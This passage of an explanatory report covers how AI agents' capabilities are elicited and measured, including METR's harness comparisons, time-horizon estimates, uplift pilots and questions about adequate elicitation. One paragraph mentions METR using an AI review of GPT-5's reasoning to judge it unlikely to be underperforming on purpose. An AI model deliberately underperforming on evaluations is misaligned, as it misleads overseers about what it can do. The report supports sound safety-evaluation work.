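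Some critics suspected that METR's general harnesses held models back, since Anthropic and OpenAI had put so much work into their own coding products. METR (2026) therefore compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It also compared GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, which has the model propose several actions and rate them before the harness carries out the best one.

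METR recalculated the horizons many times from random samples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Raising Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its estimated horizon.

The records suggest why the products didn't do better. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more work for a user who wasn't there. In one task with a limited number of queries, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes used most of them on a script that didn't print the results. People normally check these products' work, but nobody did so here. METR thinks better prompts could moderately improve the results. It also didn't test the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained for Codex. The experiment is good evidence that METR hadn't missed an easy gain from these two products,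 but it doesn't show how much a better harness might achieve.

More attempts might help on only some tasks. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, so repeated attempts would mainly help with the remaining third.

### Where the measurement stands now

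The task set can no longer measure the best models reliably. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Since May, METR has warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. METR has measured human times for only five of the set's 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, and the other times are estimates.

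Choices in the analysis can also change the result as much as switching harnesses. METR (2026) lowered recent estimates by up to 20% when it corrected a statistical mistake. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. The time it takes horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any one model's figure. In its January update, METR estimated the doubling time at about 131 days for models released since 2023.

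But equal ratios of human time may not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer and more open-ended tasks and describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its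 staff found none of the designs useful. Elicitation is probably harder on such tasks too, because testers can't use an automatic check to pick the best of many attempts.

### Measuring a person with a model

Time horizons measure what an agent can do by itself, but many safety questions are about what a person can do with a model. METR (2026) says that using a time horizon to estimate how much faster researchers work would require data on how long they spend writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. A more direct method is to give people a task and measure what they achieve.

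METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this method. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

The participants did their own elicitation, so the testers didn't have to guess what users would manage to get from the models. But the pilot covered a single ordinary engineering task and had no group working without AI. It therefore compares the two models but doesn't show how much either adds to what people can do without it. A safety evaluation of whether a model makes harm easier would also need a group working without AI.

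### When has a tester tried hard enough?

No tester can prove that a better prompt or harness doesn't exist. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have sometimes discovered a model's abilities long after its release. METR accepts that another team might try 100 strategies and, within a week, find one that brings a large gain. It therefore asks testers to declare only that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and suggests having a second team try. METR also recommends a safety margin for later improvements and has researched how large it should be.

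Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulators should require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, including that elicitation was adequate. They think many of these assumptions can't yet be justified well. A low score after serious elicitation is still useful evidence, but it applies to the methods available at the time, so testers should repeat the evaluation when better ones appear.

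Results also depend on the tester's skill. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. Its checklist should make experiments easier to repeat, but it won't make an average team excellent. Outside evaluators are at a further disadvantage because the developer usually knows more about the model and may have better harnesses.

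Evaluators can reduce this gap by asking the developer for information. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, it answered an "assurance checklist" from METR. METR reported that the answers made it more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). An AI review of GPT-5's reasoning also helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR later evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, estimated its horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes and judged it a low-risk improvement. But METR did that work under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI had to approve the published report, so readers of such reports have to rely partly on the developer's honesty.

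Another objection is that an elicited score credits the model with work done by the harness and the people who built it. This is a serious problem if someone presents the score as the model's unaided capability, but it matters less when deciding whether to release the model. If a model and a harness can do something dangerous together, the danger is the same whichever contributed more, as long as others could build or obtain a similar harness.

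When a company decides what to restrict, it still matters how much of a result came from the model and how much from the harness. If a dangerous task were like the original ComtradeBench, where the harness hardly needed a language model, withholding the model would prevent very little. Testers can check for this by running the same harness with an older model that anyone can already download. If the older model does just as well, releasing the new one adds little to the risk from that task.
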